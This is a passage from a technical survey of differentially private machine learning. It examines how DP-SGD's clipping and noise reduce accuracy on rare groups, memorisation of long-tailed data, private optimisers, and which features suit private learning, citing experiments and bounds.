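The model with one signal suggests why. At this budget, with δ = 10⁻⁶, √(2ρ) is about 1.1. A signal that makes up a hundredth of each clipped gradient (s = 0.01) has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 65 if 6,000 examples carry it, but only about 5 if 500 do. With s = 1, the ratio for 500 examples would be over 500. The privacy guarantee therefore doesn't require low accuracy on the eights, and better features could in principle recover much of the loss.

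When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov applied only clipping or only noise, accuracy on the eights was 93%. They suspect that with noise alone, the gradients of the eights were long enough to compensate. With both, the average gradient of the eights was still about 110 long after 60 epochs, ten times the length for the common digits, so the network was far from fitting the eights. But clipping cut each of those gradients to a length of 1, and a typical batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights. Longer training used up more of the privacy budget without closing the accuracy gap.

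Private training caused similar losses for darker-skinned faces, tweets in African-American English and the rarer classes in a set of nature photographs. Rarity wasn't the only factor, though. The private model classified reptiles well even though they were fairly rare in the photographs. A private language model trained on Reddit posts did worse than the ordinary one for users with medium-sized vocabularies but better for those with very small ones, because it tended to predict the most common words.

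### What clipping adds

The survey *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) reports evidence that a group's accuracy loss may depend less on its size than on the length of its inputs and their distance from the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another. Long inputs tend to produce long gradients, which clipping shortens more. A small random shift in the weights can change the predicted class of inputs near the boundary.

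Clipping changes both the length and the direction of a batch's average gradient. In *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022) separated these two effects by training two networks without noise on a version of MNIST with few eights. The first network took steps with the clipped length in the original direction, and reached 93.5% accuracy on the eights. The second took steps with the original length in the clipped direction, and reached 84.1%. On the twos, the first network reached 99.0% and the second 96.8%.

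A higher learning rate can make up for steps that are too short, but not for steps in the wrong direction. In the earlier example with the values −3, −3 and 9, clipping caused the same problem by moving the solution towards the majority.

Esipova and colleagues therefore shrink all gradients up to a length Z by the same factor, C/Z, which preserves the direction of their average. Longer gradients are cut to length C, and the algorithm adjusts Z during training to keep these few. They tested this on MNIST at ε = 5.90 and on CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, at ε = 2.49. The CelebA task was to classify gender, and the rarer group was people wearing glasses.

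| Group | Ordinary training | DP-SGD | Global scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 | 98.0% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| Digit 8, about 1% of the images | 84.3% | 26.3% | 65.5% |
| Faces without glasses | 95.8% | 86.5% | 94.2% |
| Faces with glasses | 89.7% | 74.0% | 84.5% |

The private model recognised only 26% of the eights, compared with 77% in the 2019 experiment. Both experiments used data with about 1% eights, a clipping threshold of 1, a noise multiplier of 0.8 and 60 epochs, but their networks differed. The network that did worse with privacy also did worse without it, recognising 84% of the eights compared with 97%. How much accuracy a rare class loses seems to depend heavily on how easily the network learns that class without privacy.

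For a fixed Z, global scaling takes exactly the same steps as DP-SGD with a clipping threshold of Z and a learning rate of ηC/Z. This result is not in the paper, but it follows from a little algebra. Once the learning rate is applied, both methods multiply every gradient shorter than Z by the same factor, give every longer one the same length, and add the same noise. The gains in the table must therefore come from a different clipping threshold and learning rate, which change as Z adapts during training. DP-SGD alone might achieve similar gains with well-chosen settings.

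### Does tuning close the gap?

De Oliveira and colleagues had argued in 2023 that the uneven loss arises mainly when researchers reuse settings that suit ordinary training. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested this on six datasets at ε = 5 in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*. They compared a tuned ordinary model with two private ones, one that reused the ordinary model's settings and one with settings tuned for private training. The gap in accuracy between the two groups, in percentage points, was as follows on four of the datasets:

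| Dataset | Groups | Ordinary | Private, reused settings | Private, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (re-arrest) | Women and men | 4.9 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| Adult (income) | Women and men | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| CelebA | With and without glasses | 5.4 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| MNIST with few eights | Digits 2 and 8 | 8.8 | 33.4 | 36.3 |

These are the four datasets on which private training with reused settings significantly widened the accuracy gap. Tuning fully removed the effect only on Compas, where the untuned private model had an overall accuracy of 55%, not much better than guessing. On MNIST, tuning raised overall accuracy from 89.8% to 91.9% but didn't shrink the gap, which went from 33.4 to 36.3 points, a change within the variation between runs. A practitioner who looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss the gap, because eights are about a tenth of the test images.

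The answer also depends on the measure. On the Adult dataset, private training widened the gap in accuracy but not in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On an employment dataset, it widened the gap in AUC but not in accuracy.

Demelius and colleagues also tuned the global scaling method. It reduced the accuracy gap to 25.6 points on MNIST and 8.0 on CelebA, but did not significantly reduce it on the other four datasets. For DP-SGD, they tried clipping thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Global scaling could reach higher thresholds, which may explain why it did better on MNIST, where gradients for rare digits can have norms over 100. Newer methods such as *SoftAdaClip* (2025), which makes clipping smoother, are based on the same premise that clipping suppresses the gradients of minorities most.

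### Strength, clipping and share in one bound

Xu and Chen bring these causes together in their two-patch model. It has four groups, because each of two classes has a common and a rare signal. Three quantities describe a group:

- The feature-to-noise ratio is FNR = ‖u‖/σ_n, as before, but each group has its own signal strength.
- The clipping factor is Λ = C/(‖u‖ + σ_p√d). Here σ_p√d is the typical length of the background patch, which has d coordinates with standard deviation σ_p. A smaller Λ means that clipping may shorten the group's gradients more.
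- The share γ is the fraction of all training examples that belong to the group. If class 1 makes up two thirds of the data and two thirds of its examples carry its common signal, that group has γ = 4/9.

With high probability, the group's test loss after T steps is at most

L₀ · exp(−aηΛγ‖u‖²T/m) + b/(Λγ√n) + c·m/(Λγ·FNR),

where L₀ is the loss at the start and a, b and c are constants. (The learning rate η appears in the proof but not in the published formula.) The first term is what the network hasn't yet learned, and it vanishes with enough steps. The second comes from having only n training examples. The third is the cost of privacy noise, which remains however long training continues.

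The share γ has a simple effect, because halving it doubles the second and third terms and slows the decline of the first. Signal strength is more complicated because it appears in both the FNR and the clipping factor. In the privacy term, the two combine to

Λ·FNR = (C/σ_n) · ‖u‖/(‖u‖ + σ_p√d).

The last fraction is roughly the share of the gradient that points towards the signal, so it plays the same role as s in the model with one signal. While the signal is much shorter than the background, doubling its strength nearly halves the privacy term, as doubling the group's share would. Once the signal is much longer than the background, making it stronger hardly helps because clipping removes the added strength.

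Clipping narrows the difference between strong and weak signals in Xu and Chen's model, although they name it as a source of unequal accuracy. With a background of length 2, signals of strength 4 and 0.5 have FNRs that differ by a factor of 8, but the clipping factor reduces this to 3.3 in the privacy term. Every group in the model has equally long backgrounds, so the model can't represent a group whose gradients are long for other reasons, such as busier photographs. The experiments by Esipova and colleagues are better evidence about those cases.

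The bound may also understate the harm to weak signals. The proof's inequality for a single step includes a term for the overlap between the privacy noise and a new photo's background. Carrying that term through the rest of the proof multiplies the part of the bound due to privacy by about 1 + σ_p√d/‖u‖, a factor the published theorem seems to leave out. This factor is 1.5 for the signal of strength 4, but 5 for the signal of strength 0.5.

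Apart from a part that vanishes with training, Xu and Chen's lower bound on the group's expected loss is

a′·dσ_p²/(γ·FNR²) − b′/(γ√n),

with new constants a′ and b′. Halving the signal strength quadruples the first term. Both terms contain 1/γ, so a smaller share makes the bound larger where it is positive, but doesn't affect whether it is positive. To prove that one group must do worse than another, the lower bound for the first would have to exceed the upper bound for the second. Xu and Chen's results on classes and groups only average the upper bounds, so they suggest a ranking without proving it.

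### Separating strength from frequency

Xu and Chen tested the theory on 450 synthetic training examples with d = 100 and σ_p = 0.2, which gives a background of length 2. They trained a network with 32 filters per class for 20 epochs at various levels of privacy noise. The last column below is calculated from their upper bound, with the first group's privacy term set to 1.

| Group | Signal strength | Share | Relative privacy term |
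|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, common signal | 4 | 44% | 1 |
| Class 1, rare signal | 2 | 22% | 2.7 |
| Class 2, common signal | 1.5 | 22% | 3.1 |
| Class 2, rare signal | 0.5 | 11% | 13 |

Test loss generally rose with the noise. Groups with stronger signals had lower losses, and the gaps widened as the noise increased, as the theory predicts. But the strongest signal is also the most common and the weakest is the rarest, so most of the comparisons can't separate the effect of strength from that of frequency.

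Only the two groups with a 22% share have equal frequency, and comparing them is a poor test of the effect of signal strength. Their strengths are close, and the bound predicts privacy terms that differ by only about 17%. The groups also belong to different classes, and class 1 has twice as many examples as class 2. A network that defaults to class 1 on uncertain examples would be more accurate on the group with signal strength 2 even if strength didn't matter. Giving the weakest signal to the largest group would have been a better test.

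The evidence is clearer for the effect of frequency alone. Xu and Chen trained on MNIST at ε = 3 with 3,000 images of every digit except five, and varied the number of fives. Accuracy on the fives was 97% with 3,000 images, 96% with 1,000, 93% with 500 and 71% with 100. The experiment has no non-private run for comparison, and a network might also do worse on 100 fives without privacy. The 2019 experiment with the eights partly provides this comparison, because non-private training did well there with 500 images.

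Frequency can matter within a class too. Most of the digits that Xu and Chen's private network misclassified were badly written. This fits *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026), which shows theoretically that atypical examples lose more test accuracy than the overall population.

### The padding test

To vary signal strength in real images, Xu and Chen treated the object in a picture as the signal and its surroundings as data noise. They padded each picture with a border in the background colour, then shrank it back to its original size, so more padding should mean a lower FNR. For MNIST they trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, and for CIFAR-10 they trained a network designed by Tramèr and Boneh, both with ε = 3 and C = 0.1. They also repeated the MNIST test with a vision transformer, which processes an image as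 a sequence of patches.

| Padding | MNIST, LeNet | MNIST, vision transformer | CIFAR-10, convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 93% | 58% |
| 26% | 97% | 93% | 54% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 51% |
| 62% | 94% | not reported | 48% |
| 75% | 86% | 91% | 46% |

The decline fits the theory, but shrinking a picture also removes detail. If the percentages refer to area, a digit at 75% padding occupies 14 × 14 pixels instead of 28 × 28. An ordinary network would probably lose some accuracy as well, particularly on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are small and blurry to begin with. Xu and Chen report no ordinary training on the padded images, so nobody can tell how much of the decline comes from privacy noise. (Their separate test with rotated images concerns public pre-training.)

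The vision transformer lost only two points of accuracy, and at 75% padding it beat LeNet by five. If both networks received the same images, missing detail can't explain all of LeNet's 11-point decline, because the transformer was also trained privately and could still classify those digits. LeNet's design might explain it, since a network that repeatedly reduces the resolution of its input may handle small digits badly even without privacy noise. Training both networks with and without privacy at each level of padding would show how much of the decline comes from privacy noise.

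### Private optimisers and very rare classes

Language models face a more extreme imbalance, because a few words are very common and most are rare. *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer, 2025) examines whether the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, helps private training learn rare classes.

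The analysis uses a linear model with one set of weights per class. Once the model begins to fit a class, both the average gradient for its weights and the curvature of the loss along them are roughly proportional to the class's share of the data. A learning rate low enough to keep the common classes stable is therefore too low for the rare ones. Clipping doesn't remove this imbalance, because it limits each example's gradient separately. The gradients of examples in the same class still point in similar directions and add up in proportion to their number. A rare class can thus have large per-example gradients, as the eights do, and still contribute little to the sum.

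Adam, a popular optimiser, addresses this problem in ordinary training. It divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients, so weights with small gradients take relatively larger steps. Privacy noise interferes with this. Suppose the gradient is 1 for a weight of a common class and 0.01 for a weight of a rare class, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The average squares are then about 101 and 100, so Adam divides both updates by about 10 and the rare class gains nothing. A corrected version, DP-AdamBC, subtracts the noise variance before taking the square root. This uses no extra privacy budget because the variance is known in advance.

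Tang and colleagues compared four private optimisers on 8,192 synthetic examples in 255 classes, at a very loose budget of ε = 28. Training accuracy depended strongly on how many examples a class had:

| Examples per class | Gradient descent | With momentum | Adam | DP-AdamBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 88% |
| 128 | 0% | 41% | 36% | 47% |
| 8 | about 0.5% | about 2.5% | about 1.5% | 9.5% |

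The correction improved accuracy on the rare classes but lowered it somewhat on the most common one. In the middle group, most of the improvement over plain gradient descent came from momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. The correction added another six points. Uncorrected Adam with half the noise multiplier learned the rare classes about as well as DP-AdamBC.

The inputs in this test were random and unrelated to the labels, so the model could only memorise its training examples, and the accuracies don't measure how well it would classify new ones. Another test trained a convolutional network on real images, using 330 classes made from MNIST digits with a code in the corner. It also reports only training accuracy, which for the rarest classes was 11.5% with DP-AdamBC and 4% to 7% with the other optimisers.

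The correction also enlarges signal and noise alike, because it rescales the update after the noise is added. In the example above, dividing the rare class's update by 0.01 would turn noise of 10 into noise of 1,000. This larger noise may explain why the optimisers differed more in the middle group than among classes with eight examples. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, plain gradient descent predicted one fairly common word correctly 66% of the time, compared with 73% to 75% for the other three optimisers. On the rarest words, all four had similarly poor accuracy.

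## What happens to rare examples that have to be memorised?

Five hundred images of the digit 8 share a pattern that private training could in principle learn. A pattern found in only one record is different, because the privacy guarantee is meant to hide any single record. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that on many real datasets a model must memorise such records to reach the best possible accuracy.

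### Why memorising one example can pay off

A class usually contains many subtypes, such as pictures of birds that differ in species, viewing angle and setting. Most subtypes are rare, so even a large training set contains only one example of some of them. Feldman calls such an example a singleton. If nothing else in the data helps to predict a singleton's label, a model can only label it correctly by memorising it. A model that does so will probably also label new pictures of the same subtype correctly.

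Memorising a singleton, the only training example of its subtype, is useful only if that subtype turns up again, and one example isn't enough to determine whether it will. In an extreme case that Feldman describes, half of the data comes from subtypes that each have a share of 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The other half comes from subtypes so rare that they practically never recur. A short calculation shows that about 27% of the singletons then belong to the 1/n subtypes, which are worth learning. A model that ignores all singletons fails to learn these subtypes, which make up 18% of new data. To learn them, it must also memorise the other 73% of singletons, which are useless.

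Feldman's theorem puts a price on each singleton that a model gets wrong:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ · (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong).

Here τ₁ is the expected share of new data that belongs to a subtype seen exactly once. If α is the unknown share of a subtype,

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Feldman works through a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subtypes whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are singletons, and τ₁ is 0.47/n. With ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a model that only guesses on the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

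The same reasoning can justify memorising a wrong label, because if most labels are correct, a singleton's observed label is still the best guess at its true one. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, describes useful rare examples and mislabelled ones as indistinguishable by how strongly a model memorises them. Memorising helps less as labels get less reliable, so privacy should reduce accuracy less on badly labelled data.

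All this depends on how common the rare subtypes are. If none has a share near 1/n, and the singletons come from far rarer subtypes, ignoring the singletons barely reduces accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

### Single images that matter

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on real images without private training. They used Feldman's definition of memorisation for a training example x:

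P(model labels x correctly, if trained with x) − P(model labels x correctly, if trained without x).

Measuring memorisation directly would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang estimated it by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data. They then compared the networks trained with a given image to those trained without it. On ImageNet, a large photo collection with 1,000 classes, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images.

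In a stricter test, Feldman and Zhang searched for single training images that help the model classify particular test images. The two images had to be from the same class, the training image had to have a memorisation value of at least 0.25, and including it in training had to raise the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
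|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 1,298 |

They then removed the training images in these pairs from CIFAR-100. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, and accuracy on the test images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Those test images accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, so accuracy on the rest of the test set barely changed. This matches Feldman's account, in which some subtypes have only one example in the training data.

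Some of the effect comes from how people assembled the datasets. Nearly all of the strongest pairs, those with an influence above 40 points, were near-duplicates or photos from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of those showed similar objects in different photos. Memorised details might also help in less direct ways that can't be seen in these pairs. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation can help a model combine rare features.

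### How much memorisation does the guarantee allow?

Memorisation is a difference between training with and without one record, which is exactly what the guarantee limits, whatever the training method. Consider a singleton that could belong to any of ten classes, with nothing in the other data to favour one. A model trained without it is right 10% of the time on average. Under the guarantee, including the example can raise this to at most

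e^ε · 10% + δ,

which is Feldman's bound. At ε = 1 it equals 27%. Above ε = 2.3 it exceeds 100% and no longer limits anything, but the guarantee also applies to wrong answers. Their probability is 90% without the example, and including it can't reduce this below e^(−ε) · 90%, apart from δ. At ε = 3, accuracy on such singletons can therefore be at most 96%.

For full-batch DP-SGD the limit is lower, because Gaussian noise hides a single record better than ε alone indicates. One record can cause a total shift of at most μ = √T/σ standard deviations of the accumulated noise. In the model with one signal, μ = √(2ρ). Accuracy on these singletons is at most Φ(μ − 1.28), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At δ = 10⁻⁵, an exact conversion gives μ = 0.27, 0.72 and 1.67 for the three budgets below. Feldman's paper contains neither this limit nor the one for wrong answers.

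| ε | Highest accuracy on singletons, any private method | Highest accuracy on singletons, full-batch DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 16% |
| 3 | 96% | 29% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 65% |

At ε = 1, no private method can do well on these examples. At ε = 3 and 8, the formal guarantee allows better performance than DP-SGD can achieve. A different method might do better, though nobody has shown that a practical one could approach the limits in the middle column for thousands of singletons at once.

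With k examples of the same subtype, the shift can be up to k times as large. At ε = 3, this raises the DP-SGD limit from 29% for one example to 56% for two and 99% for five. Real training will fall short of these limits, which can be reached only if each clipped gradient points entirely towards the shared pattern.

In Feldman's model, more data reduces the error from failing to memorise singletons, for the same reason. With 5,000 subtypes, ten classes and ε of about 1.8, this failure adds at least 3.5 points to the error with 10,000 examples, but only 1.5 points with 50,000. With 25,000 subtypes and 50,000 examples, it adds 3.1 points. These figures omit subtypes seen two or three times, which privacy also makes harder to learn.

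Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) prove in *How unfair is private learning?* that, on long-tailed data, a learning method can't be accurate overall, private and also more accurate on minority subpopulations. They also show that accepting lower overall accuracy can lead to good fairness even under strict privacy.

### When the background helps

Feldman's argument treats the learning method as a black box. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, by Jiaming Zhang, Huanyi Xie and colleagues, examines what happens inside a small network. The network uses an ordinary ReLU and is trained with DP-SGD, including clipping, to sort images into several classes. Each image again has a signal patch, such as the wheel, and a background patch, but here the background also carries information about the class.

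The background of an image in class y is ξ = A_y ζ. Here ζ is a random vector whose coordinates are independent and average zero, and the matrix A_y sets the directions in which backgrounds of that class vary. For example, streets behind cars might vary in their kerbs and shop fronts, and the sea behind ships in its waves. The average background is zero in every class, so the background, unlike the wheel, has no fixed pattern to learn.

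A network can still use a memorised background to classify new images. A filter that has memorised the kerb in one car photo tends to respond more strongly to new streets than to new seas, because streets vary along the same directions. The network can therefore recognise a car either by its wheel or by how closely its background resembles memorised ones. Zhang, Xie and colleagues use a noise correlation ratio to measure how useful the background is. For classes of equal size, this ratio is the typical overlap between two backgrounds of the same class divided by the typical overlap between backgrounds of different classes.

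Privacy noise does more damage to the memorised backgrounds than to the wheel, for two reasons that are visible in the terms of their error bounds:

- With 100 car photos, the pushes towards the wheel all agree and add up to 100 times a single push. The overlaps between a new street and the 100 memorised ones vary in sign and size, so they add up to only about √100, or 10, times a typical overlap.
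- Noise in a filter changes its response to a patch in proportion to the patch's length. Suppose the wheel has length 0.5 and the background has 1,000 coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives it a length of about 16. The same noise then disturbs the response to the background about 32 times as much.

Clipping also weakens both kinds of learning, but it shrinks an image's contributions to both by the same factor, so the difference between the two comes mainly from the noise.

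Unusually, the theory defines a long-tailed image as one whose background excites a filter of a network trained without privacy by at least L standard deviations. In ordinary training, a larger L can reduce the error bound for such images, because their backgrounds match what the network has memorised. Once the privacy noise is large enough, a larger L no longer reduces the bound. Zhang, Xie and colleagues conclude that privacy harms long-tailed images more than typical ones. However, they compare upper bounds on the two errors, which makes the conclusion plausible but doesn't prove it.

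### The tests at ε = 8

In their synthetic test, Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained a network with 100 filters per class on 500 examples from five classes, with d = 1,000, C = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They varied the signal strength from 0 to 3.8 and the noise correlation ratio up to 1,400, and plotted test accuracy as heat maps, on a scale from 20% (chance) to 100%.

Without privacy, accuracy rose with both signal strength and correlation ratio, and a high correlation ratio gave fairly good accuracy even when the signal strength was close to zero. With privacy, accuracy was still nearly perfect for strong signals but dropped sharply for weak ones, whatever the correlation ratio. The results were similar for Gaussian and uniform backgrounds. This experiment is the best evidence in the paper because it varies the two sources of information separately. The size of the effect is weak evidence about larger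 datasets, since with only 100 examples per class even ε = 8 requires a lot of noise.

They also tracked the filters' responses over 200 epochs, at a signal strength of 0.5 and a correlation ratio of 1,400. Without privacy, the responses to the signal and to the background were of similar size. With privacy, the response to the background fell far below the response to the signal and became negative. The plotted values are tiny, between about −0.008 and 0.006, and are averages over many examples, in which positive and negative responses cancel. These curves are weak evidence about memorisation because a filter could respond strongly to individual backgrounds and still have an average near zero.

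For real images, they trained LeNet on MNIST and a network designed for private training on CIFAR-10. To find atypical images, they computed the covariance matrix of each class's test images, which records how the pixels vary together. An image's score is the amount by which the squared size of this matrix falls when that image is left out:

score(x) = ‖Σ‖² − ‖Σ without x‖².

They then compared accuracy on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images, for subsets of various sizes. Accuracy was nearly the same for both without privacy, but clearly lower on the highest-scoring images with privacy. The plotted accuracies range from about 80% to 100% on MNIST and from about 60% to 95% on CIFAR-10, so the gaps are at most about 20 and 35 points, respectively.

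The score is a poor way to find rare subtypes, though. For a large class, it is roughly proportional to

(x − mean)ᵀ Σ (x − mean),

minus a constant. (This approximation is not in the paper.) It is highest for images that are far from the class average along directions in which many other images also vary, such as digits with very thick strokes. An image with a small detail that no other image shares can get a low score. The experiment therefore shows that private models do worse on extreme images, but not that they do so because they failed to memorise anything. Extreme images may simply lie closer to the decision boundary, which also makes them sensitive to privacy noise.

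### Does private training suppress memorisation?

Ding and colleagues conclude that a private network still memorises data noise whenever an ordinary one does, unless ε is very small. Zhang, Xie and colleagues conclude that private training suppresses memorisation. Their assumptions and measurements differ:

| | Ding and colleagues | Zhang, Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Independent of the class | Varies in a different way in each class |
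| Clipping | No | Yes |
| Effect of memorising it | Fits the training data but doesn't help on new images | Helps on new images, especially if the signal is weak |
| Measure in the synthetic test | Largest response to any training background | Response averaged over examples |

The theorems are compatible, because one concerns whether memorisation happens and the other how much of it there is. Zhang, Xie and colleagues also prove that memorisation accumulates during private training. Each step adds an amount proportional to

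Λ · (1 − p) · ‖ξ‖² / n,

where p is the probability that the network currently assigns to the correct class and Λ is the clipping factor. Clipping makes each addition smaller, and privacy noise can cancel part of the total. Ding and colleagues leave out clipping, so their network memorises each background faster than a clipped one would.

The network memorises about as much of the background whether or not it carries class information. Memorising it supplies part of the correct answer when the background carries that information, and is harmful when it doesn't, as in Ding and colleagues' model. DP-SGD doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so it weakens memorisation in both.

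The experiments seem to disagree more than the theorems do, probably because they measure different things. Ding and colleagues report the largest response, which random overlap between privacy noise and backgrounds raises, while Zhang, Xie and colleagues report the average, where the effect of that overlap mostly cancels. Training networks with and without a given example, as Feldman and Zhang did, would give a measure of memorisation that random overlap can't inflate.

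### What better features can change

Whether an example is a singleton depends on the features. Feldman notes that subtypes are artefacts of the learning method's representation and needn't match human categories. The only photo of a car from above may resemble no other car photo in its pixels. But if the model has a feature that detects windscreens from any angle, the photo resembles thousands of others in that feature. The model can then predict the photo's label from the others without memorising it, so the limits for unpredictable singletons no longer apply.

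The model with informative backgrounds offers a similar opportunity. Suppose that car backgrounds vary mainly along one direction, with a value of +3 in one photo and −3 in another. These values average to zero, so a linear model has no common pattern to learn. But both squares are 9. A feature containing the squared value would be high in nearly all car photos, so private training could learn it like any other common signal. Nobody has tested this, but it shows that some of what the small network has to memorise is a shared pattern in an inconvenient form.

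Feldman and Zhang took the features from a network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, then trained only a new linear layer on random 70% subsets. Just 38 images had a memorisation value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. The linear models were also more accurate, at 75.8% compared with 72.3%.

However, the features came from a network already trained on all of those images and their labels. The memorisation had mostly happened in the earlier layers, which the test of the last layer couldn't detect. Training the last layer with DP-SGD would not protect those images, because the features could reveal them. To avoid this, the features must come from other data, private training or a fixed design.

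Better features can't supply a fact that only one record contains. Suppose one patient in a hospital's records has a rare gene variant and had an unexpected reaction to a drug, and nothing else known about the variant or the drug would predict the reaction. Better features might help a model recognise the variant, but the model could learn about the reaction only from that patient's record. If it reliably predicted the reaction only when that record was in the training data, its predictions would reveal that the record was there. To learn the reaction under a strict privacy budget, the model needs records from more patients who had it.

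## What makes features suitable for private learning?

The simplest case to analyse is a linear classifier trained privately on fixed features. To choose between two sets of features, a practitioner can compare how many features each set has and how tightly the examples of each class cluster. It is better to measure these on similar public data, because measuring them on the private data uses some of the privacy budget.

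### Does the number of features matter?

In the worst case, it does. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta proved in 2014 that for convex problems with d weights, private training on some datasets must end with an excess loss proportional to

√(d log(1/δ)) / (nε).

A hundred times as many weights would then increase the excess loss tenfold. Yet practitioners privately adapt pre-trained models with millions of weights and often lose little accuracy.

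Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, explain how both can be true. Suppose the average gradient lies mostly in a few directions. Let G_k be the greatest length it can have once its k main directions are removed, so G_0 is its full length. For any k, the excess loss of DP-SGD then has two parts. Noise in the main directions contributes about √k/(nε), and the rest of the gradient contributes an amount that depends on G_k. If G_k shrinks at least as fast as k^(−c) for some c above 1/2, choosing the best k gives a bound proportional to

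(√log(1/δ) / (nε))^(2c/(1+2c)),

which doesn't contain d. This doesn't contradict the 2014 result, which assumes that training keeps the weights within a fixed region, while Li and colleagues let them move freely. Within a fixed region, the worst case depends on d even if the gradients lie in only a few directions.

Li and colleagues looked for this structure in DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, while training about seven million of its weights to classify the sentiment of sentences at ε = 8. Accuracy was about 90%, compared with 92% without privacy. They found the main directions of 2,000 average gradients from one run. Then they trained again, keeping only the part of each gradient that lay in the top 100 directions but still adding noise to all seven million weights. Accuracy was as good as before. This was a diagnostic test and not a private method, because the directions came from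 gradients without privacy noise, and they call it "not a complete validation" of their condition.

For a linear classifier, each example's gradient is its feature vector multiplied by one number per class. The gradients therefore vary only in directions where the features vary, so a condition on gradients becomes a condition on features.

### Classes that gather at points

Networks trained for a long time on a classification task often give all images of a class nearly the same features. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. The feature vectors of the different classes have equal length and are as far apart as possible, so with K classes the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1). Two classes point in opposite directions, and three are 120 degrees apart. *Position* (2025) describes a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 whose features occupy only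 about as many dimensions as there are classes.

*Neural Collapse Meets Differential Privacy* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses collapsed features as the ideal for private training. It measures how far an example is from this ideal by its feature shift β, the largest difference in any coordinate between the example's features and its class's ideal point. Each example has p features, and each ideal point has length 1.

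With two classes, the ideal points are e and −e. Multiplying an example's features by its label gives e + v, where v is the shift. One full-batch step from zero weights produces, apart from the learning rate,

w = n·e + (v₁ + … + v_n) + privacy noise.

The score of a new example e + v is therefore

n + (v₁ + … + v_n)·v + (privacy noise)·(e + v).

The first term is the signal. The second tends to be small because the shifts point in random directions and partly cancel. In the third, the length of the feature vectors matters twice: longer vectors require more noise to hide each record, and they also make a new example's score more sensitive to that noise. A shift with no coordinate above β has a squared length of at most pβ², so the standard deviation of the third term is at most (1 + pβ²)/√(2ρ), where ρ is the zero-concentrated privacy budget. To keep the error that privacy noise causes below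 1%, it is enough to have

n ≥ (1 + pβ²) · √(2 ln(100)/ρ).

(The theorem also states the required number of examples with the factor (1 + pβ²) squared, but its error bound implies the unsquared factor used here.) If β is at most 1/√p, the factor is at most 2 however many features there are, and in this sense good features make private learning independent of dimension. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% takes only 1.4 times as many examples.

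### Do real features meet the condition?

Wang and colleagues measured β on the CIFAR-10 training images, using features from two networks pre-trained on ImageNet. They scaled every feature vector to length 1 and used each class's average as its ideal point. The median β was about 0.10 for a vision transformer and 0.20 for a ResNet-50. The transformer has 768 features, so the condition requires a β of at most 0.036. ResNet-50 normally has 2,048 features, so its limit is 0.022.

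Neither set of features meets the condition, even though using medians makes it easier to meet than the theorem allows, which assumes that β holds for every example. The last column below is calculated from the formula above for a two-class task at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Features | p | β | pβ² | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect collapse | any | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| At the limit of the condition | 768 | 0.036 | 1 | 42 |
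| Vision transformer | 768 | 0.10 | 7.7 | 183 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.20 | 82 | 1,740 |

Two classes of CIFAR-10 together have 10,000 training images, so missing the condition is not a serious problem. The requirement grows steadily with pβ² and doesn't jump at 1.

The theorem has a second error term, for the overlap between shifts, that would exist even without privacy. In the worst case it grows with the square of pβ², and keeping it below 1% would take about 2,300 examples for the transformer and 250,000 for ResNet-50. If the coordinates of the shifts are independent, the same calculation gives 3 examples for the transformer and about 120 for ResNet-50. This range is too wide for the bound to predict how many examples real features need.

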